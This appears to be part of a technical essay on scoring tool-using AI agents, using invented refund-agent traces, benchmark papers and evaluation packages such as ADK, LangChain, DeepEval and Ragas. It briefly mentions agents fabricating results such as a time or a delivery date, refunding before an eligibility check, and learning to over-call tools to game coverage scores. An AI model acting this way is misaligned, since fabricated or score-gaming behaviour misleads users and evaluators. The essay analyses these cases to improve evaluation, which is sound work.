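The evaluator has a snapshot of the conversation and the databases at every turn. It tries to match each milestone to a snapshot and gives each match a similarity from 0 to 1, using exact comparison for a setting, for example, and word overlap for the text of a message. The matches must respect the partial order. For m milestones, the score is the best average the evaluator can find:

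milestone score = maximum over allowed matchings of (sum of the m similarities) / m

*Minefields* are events that must not happen, and matching any of them sets the whole run's score to 0. Lu and colleagues use them mainly for impossible tasks. In one such task, the agent needed the current time but had no tool to get it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, and that call was a minefield. If a $75 refund were a minefield in the refund task, trace D would score 0.

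An action taken too early can still meet a milestone that describes a state, because the state can last. If the final milestone for the refund task is "the database contains a $45 refund, after the eligibility check", trace B can satisfy it because the refund is still in the database when the agent sends its final reply, after the check. Writing the milestone as a call to `issue_refund` after the check reduces trace B's score to 3/4. Lu and colleagues also provide a guardrail that tests whether a database changed between two milestones, which could catch the early payment.

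### Rules over traces

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, express written procedures as small rules that a program can check. The rule `call(t, a)` requires a call to tool t with arguments a, and `no_call(t, a)` forbids one. The rule can leave out arguments that don't matter, and `or` allows alternatives. Four operators deal with order:

| Rule | Passes if |
|---|---|
| `after(A, anchor)` | every call A has an anchor call somewhere before it |
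| `before(A, anchor)` | every call A has an anchor call somewhere after it |
| `follows(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, with A after the anchor at least once |
| `precedes(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, with A before the anchor at least once |

The first two rules pass automatically if the agent never calls A, while the others fail unless both calls occur. The result can therefore depend on which rule is used to express a requirement. For example, the requirement to read the policy before checking eligibility could be written as `before(get_policy, check_eligibility)` or `after(check_eligibility, get_policy)`. Trace C passes the first version because it contains no `get_policy` call, but fails the second because no `get_policy` call comes before its eligibility check.

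The operators also differ when a call occurs twice. If the agent issues a refund, checks eligibility and then issues another refund, `follows(issue_refund, check_eligibility)` passes because the second refund comes after the check, but `after(issue_refund, check_eligibility)` fails because the first refund comes before it. If the agent must take an action but never too early, the evaluator needs both `call` and `after`.

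Anand and colleagues had a language model write the rules, so some could be missing. To find missing rules, the model separately described what each tool requires, and a solver searched for traces that satisfied the rules but violated that description. For an office equipment request, the rules required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse picker, but did not specify the order. The solver found a trace that assigned the picker first, and the system added `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`.

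Elkoussy and Perez combine rules of this kind into a single score. Each rule has a weight, and

compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated rules / total weight of all rules)

The rules are generated from a reference trace. A rule that the full sequence appears in order has a weight of 4. Each rule about a pair of calls or about how often the agent should call a tool has a weight of 3. A rule about choosing the right branch has a weight of 2, a rule about an argument taken from the prompt has a weight of 1.5, and a rule about a full set of exact arguments has a weight of 1.

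A simple rule set for the refund task would have one rule for the full sequence, three for the direct constraints and four that each require one call to a different tool. The total weight is 4 + 9 + 12 = 25. Trace A breaks only the full-sequence rule and scores 21/25 (0.84). Trace B breaks that rule and the rule about checking before paying, so it scores 18/25 (0.72). Trace C scores 15/25 (0.60) because its one missing call breaks the full-sequence rule, a pair rule and a count rule.

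These scores depend heavily on the choice of rules. Without the full-sequence rule, trace A would score 1. Trace C ranks below trace B because three rules overlap, and a shop might well think paying before the check is the worse mistake. Elkoussy and Perez give exact arguments a low weight because an early arithmetic error can make many later arguments wrong. A shop would probably want to weight the refund amount much more heavily.

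### When a tool is missing

If the agent never calls a required tool, the evaluator can leave that tool out of the order score or count every pair that includes it as wrong. Liu and Li leave it out, so trace C scores 1 on pairwise accuracy. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts a dependency as an error if either call is missing. It also reports a stricter score that requires every dependency in a task to be present and in order. If missing calls count as errors, trace C scores 2/3 on the direct constraints, the same as trace B. On all six pairs, it scores 3/6, below trace B's 4/6.

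Leaving missing tools out of the order score keeps it separate from coverage, but it can give an agent a higher score for calling fewer required tools. If an agent that used to produce trace C starts reading the policy first, as in trace A, its pairwise accuracy falls from 1 to 5/6 even though it now follows the procedure. Counting missing tools as errors avoids this, but a low order score may then mostly reflect missing calls. In Anand and colleagues' tests, for instance, 76% of failed checks involved a missing call. The order and coverage scores will also tend to rise and fall together, because the same omission lowers both. It seems clearer to score order only on the tools the agent called and to report coverage next to it.

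The evaluator needs a rule for runs that share fewer than two tools with the reference, which have no pairs to compare. Liu and Li set both pairwise accuracy and tau to 0 for these runs. These values contradict each other, because an accuracy of 0 means a complete reversal and a tau of 0 means no better than random. On one large benchmark, their method had an average tau of 0.096 and a tool-selection F1 of 0.271. With so few correct tools, many runs probably had no pairs to compare, and their zeros would have pulled the average down. Excluding these runs and reporting how many there were would make the result easier to interpret.

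### Repeated and simultaneous calls

Pairwise measures need a single position for each tool, but a tool called more than once has several. Liu and Li drop repeats when they extract tool sequences from recorded runs. Doing so would make trace E a perfect match but would also hide a second refund. In Elkoussy and Perez's rules, `Before` compares the first call to each tool and fails if either is missing.

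Using each tool's first call to check order makes sense for a refund, because a later check can't undo an early payment. It is too strict when the first attempt fails harmlessly. In the text message example, the agent calls `send_message` while cellular service is off, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again. Scoring by first calls counts this as an order error, because the first `send_message` call came before the agent turned the service on. Lu and colleagues' evaluator can match the milestone to the second attempt, so the agent gets full credit for recovering.

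Elkoussy and Perez also have a rule, `InstanceBefore`, that compares particular repeats, such as the second eligibility check and the second refund. It can still miss errors if the agent refunds orders in a different sequence from the one in which it checks them. In the earlier example with orders 4417 and 4502, suppose the agent checks 4417, refunds 4502, checks 4502 and refunds 4417. The first check comes before the first refund and the second check before the second refund, so both comparisons pass, although the agent refunded 4502 before checking it. To catch this, the rule has to match the order numbers as well as the tools.

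Simultaneous calls create the opposite problem, because the log shows an order that the run didn't have. An agent might request `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund` in the same response. If the log lists the check first, the trace matches the reference exactly, even though the agent decided to issue the refund before it saw the check's result. Lu and colleagues argue that agents should lose credit for making dependent calls in parallel. When their environment detects that the outcome depends on which call finishes first, it always makes the calls conflict, so a message sent in parallel with turning on cellular service fails. In the refund task, the refund would still go through, so the evaluator would have to record which calls came from the same response and require the check's result to arrive before the agent requests the refund.

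## What a perfect score does and does not imply

A perfect coverage or order score doesn't show that the agent completed the task. The definitions imply only that a successful run must have full coverage if every call on the list is necessary.

### Coverage and success

When every listed call is necessary, each successful run contains all of them, so

success rate ≤ share of runs with full coverage

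Suppose a refund agent has full coverage in 60 of 100 runs but succeeds in 75. At least 15 runs succeeded despite missing one or more listed calls. If the logs are complete and the matching rule is sound, either the list contains a call that the task didn't need or the success check passed runs that it should have failed.

Finding more runs with full coverage than successful runs proves little. If 75 of 100 runs had full coverage and 60 succeeded, up to 25 of the successes could still come from runs that lacked a required call. It is better to count those successes directly, since even one shows that something is wrong.

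Average coverage can also hide a success rate that is above the limit. In the earlier example, an agent with a 95% chance of calling each of twelve required tools had an average coverage of 0.95, but only 54% of its runs had full coverage. A 70% success rate would be below the average coverage but above the 54% limit.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, use a game in which an agent has to open a set of locked doors. It can assemble a machine that supplies the keys or search for the keys one by one. The success rate splits exactly into two parts:

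P(success) = P(success with the machine) + P(success without it)

The second part would be 0 if the machine were the only route, but the game leaves the slow route open so that building the machine is a real choice. Anyone who puts a tool on a required list assumes that the second part is 0 for that tool.

That assumption is often doubtful. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynamicMCPBench* that nobody can recover a fixed tool list from the user's request alone, so such lists accumulate spurious "required" tools. They derive their own requirements from successful runs and discard a task if its reference run doesn't meet them, which removes roughly a quarter of the drafts. This test shows that a required step occurred in a run that worked, but not that the run needed it. They therefore audited 100 tasks by hand and found that the reference runs supported 98.9% of the requirements,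 and that all of the supported ones were necessary.

Full coverage does not guarantee success, even when the list of required calls is perfect. Trace D makes every required call but fails because it refunds $75. Similarly, an agent with a higher tool-use score than another may complete fewer tasks. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent trained with IPR had a higher tool F1 than one trained with AgentPRM (35.6% against 32.1%) but completed fewer tasks (21.8% against 24.7%).

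### Order and success

Under the same matching rule, every exact match is also an in-order match, and every in-order match has full coverage. The pass rate therefore stays the same or rises from exact match to in-order match to coverage. The success rate can exceed the in-order rate if orders other than the reference order also work. In Trace A, for example, the agent departs from the reference order by reading the policy first and still succeeds.

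Perfect scores on the pairwise measures that Liu and Li use don't even imply full coverage, since in trace C the agent gets perfect scores without opening the policy.

Whether an order is necessary also depends on what counts as success. The shop requires the eligibility check before the refund, but trace B passes because the final-state check tests only for a single $45 refund. If many successful runs issue the refund too early, this shows that the success check doesn't test the shop's rule, not that the rule is pointless.

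*GroundEval* (2026) takes the stricter view that, for agents working in systems whose state changes, "the evidence path is part of the answer". By this standard, a true answer counts as incorrect if the agent could not have reached it within the task's limits on access, timing and cause. A shop that agreed would count traces B and C as failures, and full coverage in the right order would again be necessary for success. If the shop cares only about the amount paid, it should remove the requirements that don't affect that amount.

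### The four combinations

In the table below, a trace passes the call score if it contains all four tool names and satisfies the three ordering constraints. Success means a single refund of $45.

| Call score | Task | Refund traces | What the agent may have done | What may be wrong with the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Success | A | Followed the procedure, or made calls that it didn't need | Both checks overlook a harmful extra call |
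| Pass | Failure | D | Used a wrong argument, ignored a result or made a harmful extra call | The reference lacks a necessary call, or the success check rejects a good result |
| Fail | Success | B, C | Skipped or delayed a step, or found another valid route | The reference demands an unnecessary call or order, or the success check is too lenient |
| Fail | Failure | None | Stopped early or chose the wrong tools | A faulty reference makes a correct run fail both checks |

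Some traces move to different rows if the calls are scored differently. Trace A moves to the third row under exact match, and trace B moves to the first row if the score measures coverage without order. If arguments must match, trace D drops to the last row.

The last row can be misleading because the two failing scores seem to confirm each other. In *τ-bench*, the reference calls also produce the goal state, so one mistake in them can make both scores wrong. If the refund task mistakenly used the toaster's price, the goal would be a $30 refund, and an agent that correctly refunded $45 would fail both the final-state check and a call score that compares arguments. When Kamiński and colleagues re-scored their 750 test tasks against the tasks' own reference runs, 104 were inconsistent, and these were 4.3 times more likely to be failed by every model.

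The first row has its own uncertainty, because a call can accompany a correct answer without contributing to it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) therefore compares each run with a run without tools. Both runs may be right, both may be wrong, or the tools may have corrected a wrong answer or made a right answer wrong. Trace A's cell does not include this comparison.

### Perfect calls and a bad result

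The simplest way for an agent to fail a task despite a perfect score is to pass a wrong argument. If the agent refunds $45 on order 4471 instead of 4417, another customer gets the money, but coverage by name is still 4/4. Checking the arguments against the tool's schema doesn't catch the error, since 4471 is also a valid order number. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studies this kind of error by replacing one argument in the first call with a wrong but valid value and measuring the effect on the final answer.

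An exact comparison with the reference would catch the wrong order number, but not an agent that ignores what its tools return. Suppose the customer asks only whether the kettle qualifies for a refund. The agent calls `find_order`, `get_policy` and `check_eligibility` with the right arguments, the check returns "eligible", and the agent tells the customer no. The trace matches the reference exactly, and a final-state check also passes because the database hasn't changed. As Arora and colleagues note, a record of calls doesn't show that the agent used their results. To catch this error, the evaluator has to check the reply.

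Agents can also invent results. An agent that completes trace A and then promises that the money will arrive in two days, when no tool returned a date, still has full coverage and an acceptable order. If it says it has issued a refund but never called `issue_refund`, the missing call lowers its coverage.

*Beyond the Final Answer* describes a way to look for unsupported claims. The evaluator stores each call, its input and its result in an "evidence bank", and an LLM judge decides whether each step of the agent's reasoning follows from the evidence so far. The hallucination score is the share of steps that don't follow from it. Background knowledge counts as unsupported even if it is correct, so this test could flag the guessed 30-day window in trace C.

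Extra calls can do damage without lowering coverage. Suppose the agent completes trace A and then refunds the toaster in a separate $30 call. Coverage is still 4/4, and the calls still satisfy all three ordering constraints. ExcessScore falls, but no more than it does for a repeated look-up.

*AgentTrustCI* (2026) addresses this with two lists, one of forbidden tools and one of tools the agent must not call twice. The evaluator checks both lists before it compares the sequence. Putting `issue_refund` on the no-repeat list would catch the toaster refund, but it would also fail an agent that correctly refunds two separate orders.

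A later call can also hide the harm done by an earlier one. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) gives the example of an agent that transfers money by mistake and then reverses the transfer. The final balance is right, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong place.

They represent each task as an *automaton*, a map of the stages of the task and the calls allowed at each stage. A call that isn't allowed at the current stage counts as harmful and leaves the agent at that stage. The evaluator drops allowed calls that don't advance the task and computes

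harmful-call rate = harmful calls / remaining calls

If the automaton allows only the two valid orders of the refund task, trace B has one harmful call out of four, the early refund. Trace C has two harmful calls out of three, because skipping the policy makes both later calls premature. A single omission can therefore produce a high rate of harmful calls. In one of their robot tasks, the agent did not open the gripper, and the evaluator recorded three harmful calls.

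### Calling every tool

If the refund agent calls each of its 20 tools once, its coverage by name is 4/4. But only four of the 20 calls match the reference, so ExcessScore is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

The same trick can also produce a pass on in-order match. If the agent goes through all 20 tools four times, the evaluator can find the first reference call in the first round, the second in the second, and so on, whatever the order within each round. But the run contains 80 calls, so ExcessScore falls to 0.05.

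The efficiency measure in *CORE* divides the length of a valid route by the number of calls and gives the same two values, 0.2 and 0.05. *EnvFactory* (2026) builds a penalty for long sequences into a training reward:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference, R_state compares the final database with the expected one, and P_length is the length penalty. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts. The reward combines them because neither the reference sequence nor the final database alone is enough to determine whether a run was correct.

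These measures detect indiscriminate calling but don't measure its consequences. If one of the 20 tools deletes the customer's account, the evaluator still needs a list of forbidden calls or a check for unwanted changes.

### Correct runs that lose marks

A reference can include an unnecessary call merely because its author made it. Suppose the refund task's author opened the customer's profile out of habit, adding a fifth call, `get_customer`, to the reference. Trace A drops to 4/5 and fails under all-or-nothing scoring, although it contains every call the refund needed. If a developer used this score for training, the agent would learn to open customer profiles for no reason.

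An agent that recovers from an error can also lose marks. Suppose `get_policy` times out, and the agent finds the same policy on the shop's help pages and completes the refund correctly. If only successful calls count, the agent scores 3/4. If the score is based on tool names, the failed call still counts and the agent scores 4/4, but so does an agent that ignores the timeout and guesses the policy.

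To tell these agents apart, *Beyond the Final Answer* has an LLM judge look at the step after each tool failure. The agent gets credit if it acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, but not if it keeps calling the broken tool.

Equivalent tools cause a similar problem. If the reference contains five `find_order` calls and the agent gets the same five orders with one `find_orders` call, its coverage is 0/5. One solution is to list the interchangeable tools for each requirement. In the full set of tasks that Kamiński and colleagues released, 15.5% of the 4,651 tool requirements accept at least two tools, and some accept as many as twelve.

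Another solution is to break the larger call into its parts. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns common sequences of calls into "skills" that an agent can run in one step. The system records each call inside a skill, so an evaluator could compare those calls with the reference. In the paper's tests, the agent made about 15.5% fewer decisions than underlying calls. A score that counted each skill as one unfamiliar tool would penalise the agent for this.

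A batch call isn't always an acceptable substitute, though. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hands files to a batch tool although the user told it to read them another way. Even if the tool processes the right files, the agent has disobeyed the instruction.

### Counting the valid orders

Suppose a travel-planning agent has to look up a flight, a hotel, a rental car and the weather before it writes an itinerary. The four look-ups don't depend on each other, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid orders. Exact match against one reference accepts only one of them. An agent that chose a valid order at random would pass about 4% of the time, even though it never made an ordering mistake.

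Pairwise accuracy is less harsh but can rank runs wrongly. The five calls form ten pairs. Only the four pairs that include the itinerary matter, because each look-up must come before it, and the order of the other six is arbitrary. If the agent makes the look-ups in the reverse of the reference order and then writes the itinerary, it scores 4/10. If it writes the itinerary first and then makes the look-ups in the reference order, it scores 6/10, although the itinerary can't use any of the look-up results.

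The number of valid orders depends on which calls must come before others. The single refund has two valid orders. The earlier task with two refunds has seven calls and 52 valid orders, if the agent must read the policy before either eligibility check and check each purchase before refunding it.

The same problem arises outside customer service. *ALRM* (2026), on robots that handle objects, points out that a robot told to move everything into a basket can do so in any order. Its evaluation therefore gives the reference to an LLM judge instead of requiring the same sequence. Arguments can also differ between equally good runs. *EnvFactory* gives the example of a `limit` on the number of search results.

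### What better references cost

For ordering, these examples mostly show only that a single reference is too rigid, which a defender of order scores could point out. Four constraints cover all 24 orders of the travel task. If each look-up also had two interchangeable tools, there would be 24 × 16 = 384 valid sequences, but the evaluator would still need only those four constraints and four short lists of tools.

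*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) shows how to generate the valid routes from such constraints. In one example, a user wants a presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create the presentation file, find the film rankings, get details of the top film and make the slides. The details depend on the rankings, and the slides depend on the details and the file. A program finds five valid routes, including two in which the agent makes some calls at the same time. After each step, the evaluator discards the routes that don't match the agent's calls so far, and the run fails if none remain.

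Finding the right constraints takes the most work. Yu and colleagues identified the dependencies by hand. Michelakis and colleagues created about ten tasks for each of 14 simulated settings and manually verified an automaton for every task. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls annotating every valid route "prohibitively expensive".

Generating requirements from successful runs reduces the work but can miss alternatives. The audit by Kamiński and colleagues checked that the listed alternatives were equivalent, but not that the list was complete, and an agent that uses an equivalent tool that isn't listed fails. The benchmark also replays recorded tool results so that every model faces the same conditions. A call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, even if it would have worked on the live system. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as lower bounds.

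More flexible references also help only with correct runs that would otherwise fail. They don't catch the $75 refund in trace D or the invented delivery date, because those runs already pass. They can even let more bad runs pass, as happened with trace B when the only constraints were those that the refund software enforces.

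## How evaluation software computes the scores

Developers often use an evaluation package to compute these scores. Packages have similar names for different calculations, so the same trace can pass in one package and fail in another. Two traces illustrate this. In trace A, the agent reads the policy before it finds the order. In a new trace, F, the agent opens the customer's profile with `get_customer` and then makes the four reference calls in order. Both runs follow the shop's procedure and refund $45.

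### The packages

Sigler and Nardini's *Introducing agent evaluation in Vertex AI Gen AI evaluation service* (2025) announced six trace scores for Google Cloud users, and Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* still listed the same six in September 2026. Exact match, in-order match, any-order match and a check for one named tool each give 0 or 1, while precision and recall are fractions.

Google also publishes the Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* describes one trace score, which uses exact match unless the developer chooses in-order or any-order match. ADK scores each user request 0 or 1 and averages the results, so an agent that matches the reference on one of two requests scores 0.5. MLflow's *Google ADK* describes the same score, with the same default, in the MLflow experiment-tracking platform.

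LangChain, a company that makes agent-building software, has a package called `agentevals` that works with its LangSmith evaluation service. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* lists four modes, all of which return true or false:

- `strict` requires the same messages and calls in the same order.
- `unordered` requires the same calls in any order.
- `superset` requires at least the reference calls.
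- `subset` allows only calls that are in the reference.

The remaining packages offer fewer scores. DeepEval's *Tool Correctness* (as of November 2026) compares tool names, ignores order by default, and returns a fraction, with 0.5 or above counting as a pass. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use* defines two scores. ToolCallAccuracy is the share of correct arguments, or 0 if the tools are called out of sequence. ToolCallF1 ignores order, but counts a call as a match only if all its arguments are correct.

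Mastra's *Tool call accuracy scorers* include a code-based scorer that compares only tool names and gives 0 or 1. It checks for either one expected tool or a list of tools in order, and a strict option forbids other calls. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* also compare tool names. ToolCorrectness passes or fails a run based on which tools it called, and TrajectoryMatch scores the sequence of calls from 0 to 1.

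| Score | Arguments count | Extra calls penalised | Order counts | Result | Trace A | Trace F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud and ADK, exact (ADK default) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Cloud and ADK, in-order | Apparently | No | Yes | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google Cloud and ADK, any-order | Apparently | No | No | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google Cloud, precision | Apparently | Yes | No | Fraction | 1 | 0.8 |
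| Google Cloud, recall | Apparently | No | No | Fraction | 1 | 1 |
| LangChain, `strict` | Yes | Yes | Yes | True/false | False | False |
| LangChain, `unordered` | Yes | Yes | No | True/false | True | False |
| LangChain, `subset` | Yes | Yes | No | True/false | True | False |
| LangChain, `superset` | Yes | No | No | True/false | True | True |
| DeepEval, default | No | Yes | No | Fraction | 1 | 0.8 |
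| Ragas, ToolCallAccuracy, default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fraction | 0 | 0 |
| Ragas, ToolCallF1 | Yes | Yes | No | Fraction | 1 | 0.89 |
| Mastra, strict order | No | Yes | Yes | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastra, flexible order | No | No | Yes | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pydantic, ToolCorrectness, default | No | Yes | No | True/false | True | False |
| Pydantic, TrajectoryMatch, default | No | Yes | Yes | Fraction | 0.75 | 0.89 |

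Trace A gets full marks on nine of the sixteen scores and zero on six. Trace F gets full marks on five and zero on seven.

### Similar names, different scores

Trace F passes comfortably on "tool correctness" in DeepEval, with a score of 0.8, but fails in Pydantic. "In-order" matching also differs. In Google's version, trace A fails and trace F passes. Pydantic computes F1 from the longest common subsequence, which gives trace A 0.75 and trace F 0.89, so both would pass at a threshold of 0.7. UiPath's *Tool Call Order Evaluator* also grades order on a continuous scale by default.

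"Tool call accuracy" is the name used least consistently. Trace F scores 0 on the Ragas metric and 1 on Mastra's scorer in flexible mode. The *Tool Call Accuracy* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics divides correct calls by reference calls, which gives trace F 4/4. The entry also requires calls to match "in both sequence and correctness" but doesn't explain how to count a call that is out of place. Trace A could score 2/4 if calls must be in the same positions, or 3/4 if the evaluator uses the longest common subsequence.

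Mastra has another scorer with this name that uses an LLM judge to decide whether each call was appropriate. The score is the number of appropriate calls divided by the sum of the calls made and any calls the judge considers missing. Trace F would score 1 if the judge considered opening the profile appropriate, and 0.8 if not.

### Arguments, missing calls and repeats

Trace D, with its $75 refund, gets a perfect score in DeepEval, Pydantic and the code-based scorer in Mastra, because they compare only tool names by default. DeepEval can also compare arguments if the developer turns that on, and Pydantic has a separate argument check. Trace D fails all four LangChain modes. It scores 0.75 on ToolCallF1 and about 0.88 on ToolCallAccuracy, assuming Ragas averages the argument scores over the four calls.

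Google's rules are less explicit about arguments. ADK counts a wrong argument as a failure under exact match, but its rules for the other two match types don't mention arguments. A change proposed on GitHub would add an option, off by default, to ignore arguments in all three types, which implies that all three normally compare them. Google Cloud's sample data contains calls that differ from the reference only in a device or user number, which suggests that its scores also compare arguments.

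Requiring every argument to match exactly can be too strict. In *Feature Request*, SatoAoaka complained that ADK gave a score of 0 to agents that called the intended tools with slightly different values. According to the *AgentEvals* page on PyPI, the Python package index, LangChain's package lets developers set a different matching rule for each tool, such as ignoring capital letters in a city's name, or list the fields that must match exactly.

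Some scores don't check whether required calls are missing. Trace C passes `subset` because every call it contains is in the reference, and an agent that makes no calls would also pass.

Repeated calls cause a different problem. Google Cloud computes precision by counting the calls in the trace that also appear in the reference. Taken literally, this gives trace F a precision of 4/5 but trace E 5/5, because both of trace E's `find_order` calls appear in the reference. Pydantic's ToolCorrectness counts repeated calls separately, so it fails trace E.

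Pydantic leaves out failed tool calls by default, so an error followed by a successful retry doesn't count as an extra call. The package reads the calls from an execution log and returns a failing result if no log is available, instead of leaving the run unscored. It also can't detect tools that run on a model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search, so a required search there would be counted as missing.

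### Contradictions and version changes

DeepEval's documentation describes its metric as checking whether the agent called every expected tool, which is coverage. But its formula divides the number of correct calls by the number of calls made, which is precision. The table uses the formula. Trace C scores 3/3 under the formula and 3/4 under the description, while trace F scores 4/5 under the formula and 4/4 under the description. In one documentation example, the agent calls the right tools in a different order from the reference, and the metric accepts them even with order checking turned on.

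One example in the Ragas documentation has an arithmetic error. The agent makes both expected calls and one extra call, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. The example gives F1 as 0.67, but the formula on the same page gives 0.80.

Scores can also change between versions. licux (2025), in *Incorrect calculation at ToolCallAccuracy*, reported that extra calls did not lower the Ragas score. The current definition requires an exact sequence by default, so trace F should now score 0, though it may have scored 1 before. Ragas has deprecated the older programming interface and plans to remove it in version 1.0. Before comparing scores over time, a developer should record the package version and settings and test the package on a few traces with known errors.

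### Grading the path or the outcome

The choice of package matters less if developers shouldn't be scoring the sequence of calls at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, calls tests that require a set sequence of tool calls too rigid. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect, so the guide usually prefers grading what the agent produced. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It failed the evaluation as written but found a better solution for the user. (The airline might have taken a different view.)

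Checks on the outcome can also be brittle. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes and a switch to less restrictive software around the model. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the traces, whichever kind of check produced the scores.

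Checking the sequence of tool calls is most justified when the task itself requires a particular sequence. ADK recommends trace matching for workflows that require certain calls in a certain order, and for tasks where a small change in order or arguments can produce a very different result. LangChain gives the example of looking up a policy before authorising an action, which resembles the kettle case. Checking only the outcome would miss the early refund in trace B.

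ADK also recommends trace matching for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed behaviour on established cases. A reference sequence is easier to justify here because a mismatch only has to show that something changed. If an updated refund agent starts producing trace A, a developer can read the trace, see that it is fine and update the reference. In a benchmark that compares agents, someone might not be there to make that correction.

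Sigler and Nardini argue for trace scores on the grounds that developers need to understand why an agent acts as it does. A list of calls doesn't contain those reasons, but it can help locate a failure. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) make this case for coding agents. They describe teams that see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and don't know why, and they suggest adding small tests of single actions. One such test asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and passes only if the agent searches the web. A check on the answer alone could pass an agent that guessed correctly.

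Mullen and Gunderman, both engineers at Google, still agree with much of Anthropic's objection. They use strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence, and an LLM judge can instead assess whether the agent solved the problem safely. Because single runs are noisy, they prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs rather than block a code change after one failure. They keep end-to-end benchmarks alongside the small tests.

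Anthropic's example of a refund test checks both the final state and the tool calls. The final state must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the agent must make calls to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. Anthropic uses this example to illustrate the available checks and expects real tests to use fewer. The test doesn't require the identity check to come first, so it measures coverage rather than order. Its $100 limit would allow trace D's $75 refund.

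The guide also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Recall can show that difference, while any-order match gives both agents 0. The guide warns against testing only the cases where an agent should use a tool. When Anthropic's team tested web search in Claude, they included questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Without such questions, an agent could learn to search for almost everything with no loss in its coverage scores.

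Most reasons for checking the path don't require matching a full sequence of calls. The built-in matching modes take a single list of calls, but a developer can make that list short. An in-order test for only `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund` passes traces A and F and fails trace B. A separate test for `get_policy` catches trace C. The developer would still need a final-state check to catch a second refund.

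## Benchmarks that report call scores and task success together

The invented refund runs show that call scores and task success can disagree, but not how often this happens with real agents. Several benchmarks report both for the same tasks. Agents with better call scores usually complete more tasks, but the relationship is loose. Some benchmarks also define the two scores so that they have to rise together.

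### Matching tools and correct answers

In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel, finance and music. They count 5,670 queries, although their breakdown by field adds up to 5,870. *Parallel* queries need several independent calls, while *sequential* queries need a chain of calls, each using the output of the one before. Most references contain three to about ten calls.

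Each parallel reference has two versions of the user's request. The simple version states exactly what the user wants, such as hotels sorted by review score. The hard version only hints at it, for example by asking for hotels with a good record.

*Exact match* is 1 if the model used the same tools as the reference, based only on tool names. *Inclusion* is the share of reference tools that the model used, so it measures coverage by name. An LLM judge decides whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

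| Model and queries | Exact match | Inclusion | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4, simple parallel | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| Claude-4, hard parallel | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| Claude-4, sequential | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| GPT5-mini, hard parallel | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.380 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, hard parallel | 0.216 | 0.538 | 0.263 |

The paper's introduction describes inclusion as covering call order too, but its metrics section defines it only as a proportion of tools. The references for parallel queries are unordered sets, so exact match can't test order on those queries either. None of the published scores measures order separately from coverage.

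On simple queries, Claude-4 answered 90.5% correctly but used only 85.5% of the reference tools on average, a measure called inclusion. It used every reference tool on at most 85.5% of these queries, because each such query scores 1 in the average. It therefore answered at least 5% of the simple queries correctly without using every reference tool. Accuracy was also higher than inclusion for eight of the other nine models.

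There are several possible reasons. He et al. cite earlier findings that models can answer from memory even after calling the wrong tools. The judge may also have accepted some wrong answers, and some of the listed tools may be unnecessary. For example, in one published travel reference, the call for hotel reviews returned only an error message.

The mismatch was larger when a search program picked 20 tools for Claude-4 to choose from. On hard queries, one search program found only 58.5% of the reference tools. Exact match fell to 0.031, but accuracy was 0.264, so Claude-4 answered at least 23% of the queries correctly using a set of tools that differed from the reference set.

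A higher call score doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On hard queries, GPT5-mini matched the reference tools less often than Gemini-2.5-flash, but its accuracy was 12 percentage points higher. Claude-4's call scores also rose while its accuracy fell when it used ReAct, a method in which the model reads each result before deciding on the next call. Its exact match on hard queries rose from 0.445 to 0.463, and its inclusion and argument scores rose slightly, but its accuracy fell from 0.517 to 0.418. He and colleagues conclude that ReAct consistently improves tool use, but here only the call scores improved.

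### What a correlation of 0.36 means

Averages like these don't show whether runs with better calls also had better answers. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations that address this more directly. The benchmark has 403 Earth-science tasks in which agents calculate numbers by combining weather data, satellite images, maps and simulations. The references contain about 24,500 steps, or roughly 60 per task.

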